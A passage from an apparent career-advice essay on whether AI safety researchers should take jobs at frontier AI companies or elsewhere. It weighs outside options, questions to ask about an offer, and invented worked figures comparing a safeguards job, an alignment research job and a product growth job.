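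Since he wrote, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic and OpenAI have started to let independent evaluators see what they are doing, so outside testers are at less of a disadvantage. But outside testers still need the companies' permission, and a job at one of the companies is still the surer way to do research that needs months of experiments on an unreleased model.

Chughtai worried that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI can rarely sell their shares. Anthropic's stock market listing should ease that problem once its staff are free to sell. Speaking freely looks harder, since OpenAI has fired three safety researchers in a dispute over confidential information, and 80,000 Hours has accused Google of introducing clauses that gag staff.

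Outside critics have also shown that they can influence a company, at least a little. This autumn Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law on AI. By Wiblin's account, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden many state safety laws. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about the states. Wiblin thought the promised changes did not address his main objection, because states would still be unable to stop a dangerous training run. He also said the secrecy had made it very hard for employees to object, so in this case working for the company gave most of them little advantage over outsiders.

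### Work outside the companies

The alternatives have multiplied since 2023. 80,000 Hours recommends government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also suggests research groups such as METR, Apollo and Redwood, think tanks such as RAND, and several universities. Another option is a company that uses AI, for example in medicine, without advancing the most capable systems. Rodriguez adds Encode and the Secure AI Project, which campaign for state laws, and the Midas Project, which tells the public what AI companies are doing.

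These employers are hard to join, even though they complain of being short-staffed. Conor Barnes, in *All of Conor Barnes's Comments + Replies*, gives two reasons from his experience of managing the job board. Applicants often have impressive qualifications but lack the skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. And an organisation that needs more people may not have enough managers to supervise them.

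The value of an outside job depends on the researcher's chance of getting it. In the earlier worked example, the outside job was worth 0.008 percentage points and joining the company 0.006. If she has an even chance of getting the outside job, and would otherwise do nothing useful, its expected value falls to 0.004, which is less than the value of joining the company. She can avoid most of this guesswork by applying to both at once and, if the company's offer comes first, asking for a few more weeks to decide.

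### Questions to ask about an offer

A title such as "alignment researcher" doesn't show what an applicant would do each day, so she can ask what the team finished in the past six months, who chose the projects, and what happened the last time the team found a serious problem. 80,000 Hours has said it would reconsider listing a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year, and she could use the same test. She should also watch for the role changing during hiring, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for risk-reducing jobs towards other posts.

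Next she needs some idea of who would do the work if she didn't. A hiring manager may not describe the runner-up, but will probably tell her how long the post has been open and whether the company would fill it if she declined. If it has been empty for eight months, her joining may bring the work forward by most of a year. If three strong candidates are waiting, she should count only what she would do better than they would.

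A researcher can test what the user base contributes by imagining that the company loses nine tenths of its users overnight but keeps the same models, staff and budget. If her work would then do less to prevent harm, the users strengthen the safety case for her job, but if the main loss would be to the company's income, they strengthen only the commercial case.

Her best outside option has to be a particular job at a particular employer, because "something in policy" is too vague to compare with a signed contract. She should consider what she could publish there and whom she could help. Rogero warns in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that a company may forbid employees to take important safety discoveries elsewhere, so the researcher should read the confidentiality terms before deciding how much good her research would do.

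Finally, she can write down what would make her leave, as Carlini and Carlsmith did. Such conditions work better if she can afford to act on them, and 80,000 Hours recommended in 2023 having savings that would last at least six to twelve months. It also advises keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company, since they may notice before she does that her reasons for staying have changed.

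### Three offers from one company

Suppose a company has a billion weekly users and offers a researcher three jobs. In the first, she would improve how its chatbot responds to people in a mental health crisis. In the second, she would develop and publish a method for detecting hidden goals in AI models. In the third, she would persuade more users to subscribe.

The figures below are invented. Each week, one user in 100,000 has a conversation that makes a crisis worse. Her safeguard would prevent a tenth of these cases, and without her, someone else would build it 13 weeks later. Three frontier companies would adopt her detection method. Subscriptions bring in $5 a year per user, and her growth work would raise that income by 1 per cent.

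| Job | Effect at 100 million users | Effect at 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | 1,300 people spared harm | 13,000 people spared harm |
| Published alignment research | 3 companies use the method | 3 companies use the method |
| Product growth | $5 million more income a year | $50 million more income a year |

The size of the user base matters most for the safeguards job, where the multiplier version of the argument is strongest. It gives her a strong reason to accept, provided the company will release the fix even if people then use the chatbot less. She should ask whether it has ever released such a fix. The size of the user base would matter much less to her decision if she worked instead on stopping the chatbot from helping with biological weapons.

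The research job is worth almost the same at either size. Its value depends on whether the method works, whether she can publish it and whether other developers adopt it. Popularity may help indirectly, by bringing in money for computing power or attention to her paper. But if the company exercised a right to keep the method secret, only one company would use it instead of three, and another 900 million users wouldn't make up for the other two. She should negotiate her right to publish before she thinks about the company's reach. She should also ask whether Redwood or a university could give her enough access to do the same work.

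The growth job is to earn more income from a large user base, and that work does not itself make anyone safer. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez describes how a company that holds back risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, and a growth team's job is to win that competition.

The researcher could still have a safety reason to accept if the company's growth lowered the risk. Suppose it spends $2.5 million of the extra $50 million on safety research and $25 million on training more capable models. Each dollar of safety research would then have to reduce the risk by more than ten times as much as each dollar of training increased it. The case for accepting would be stronger if the new subscribers came from a less careful rival, which would then have less to spend on racing, or if the company used the influence its income gave it to slow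 the others down. She would need evidence for these claims from the company's record.

Without that evidence, she may still want the job for the salary or because she likes the product, and the comparison doesn't make that wrong. But if she wants to reduce the risk from AI, she can use the same talent elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How to Pivot to AI Safety Without Restarting Your Career* notes a growing demand for people with marketing experience who can explain AI safety to the public, because specialists have written most of the material for one another.
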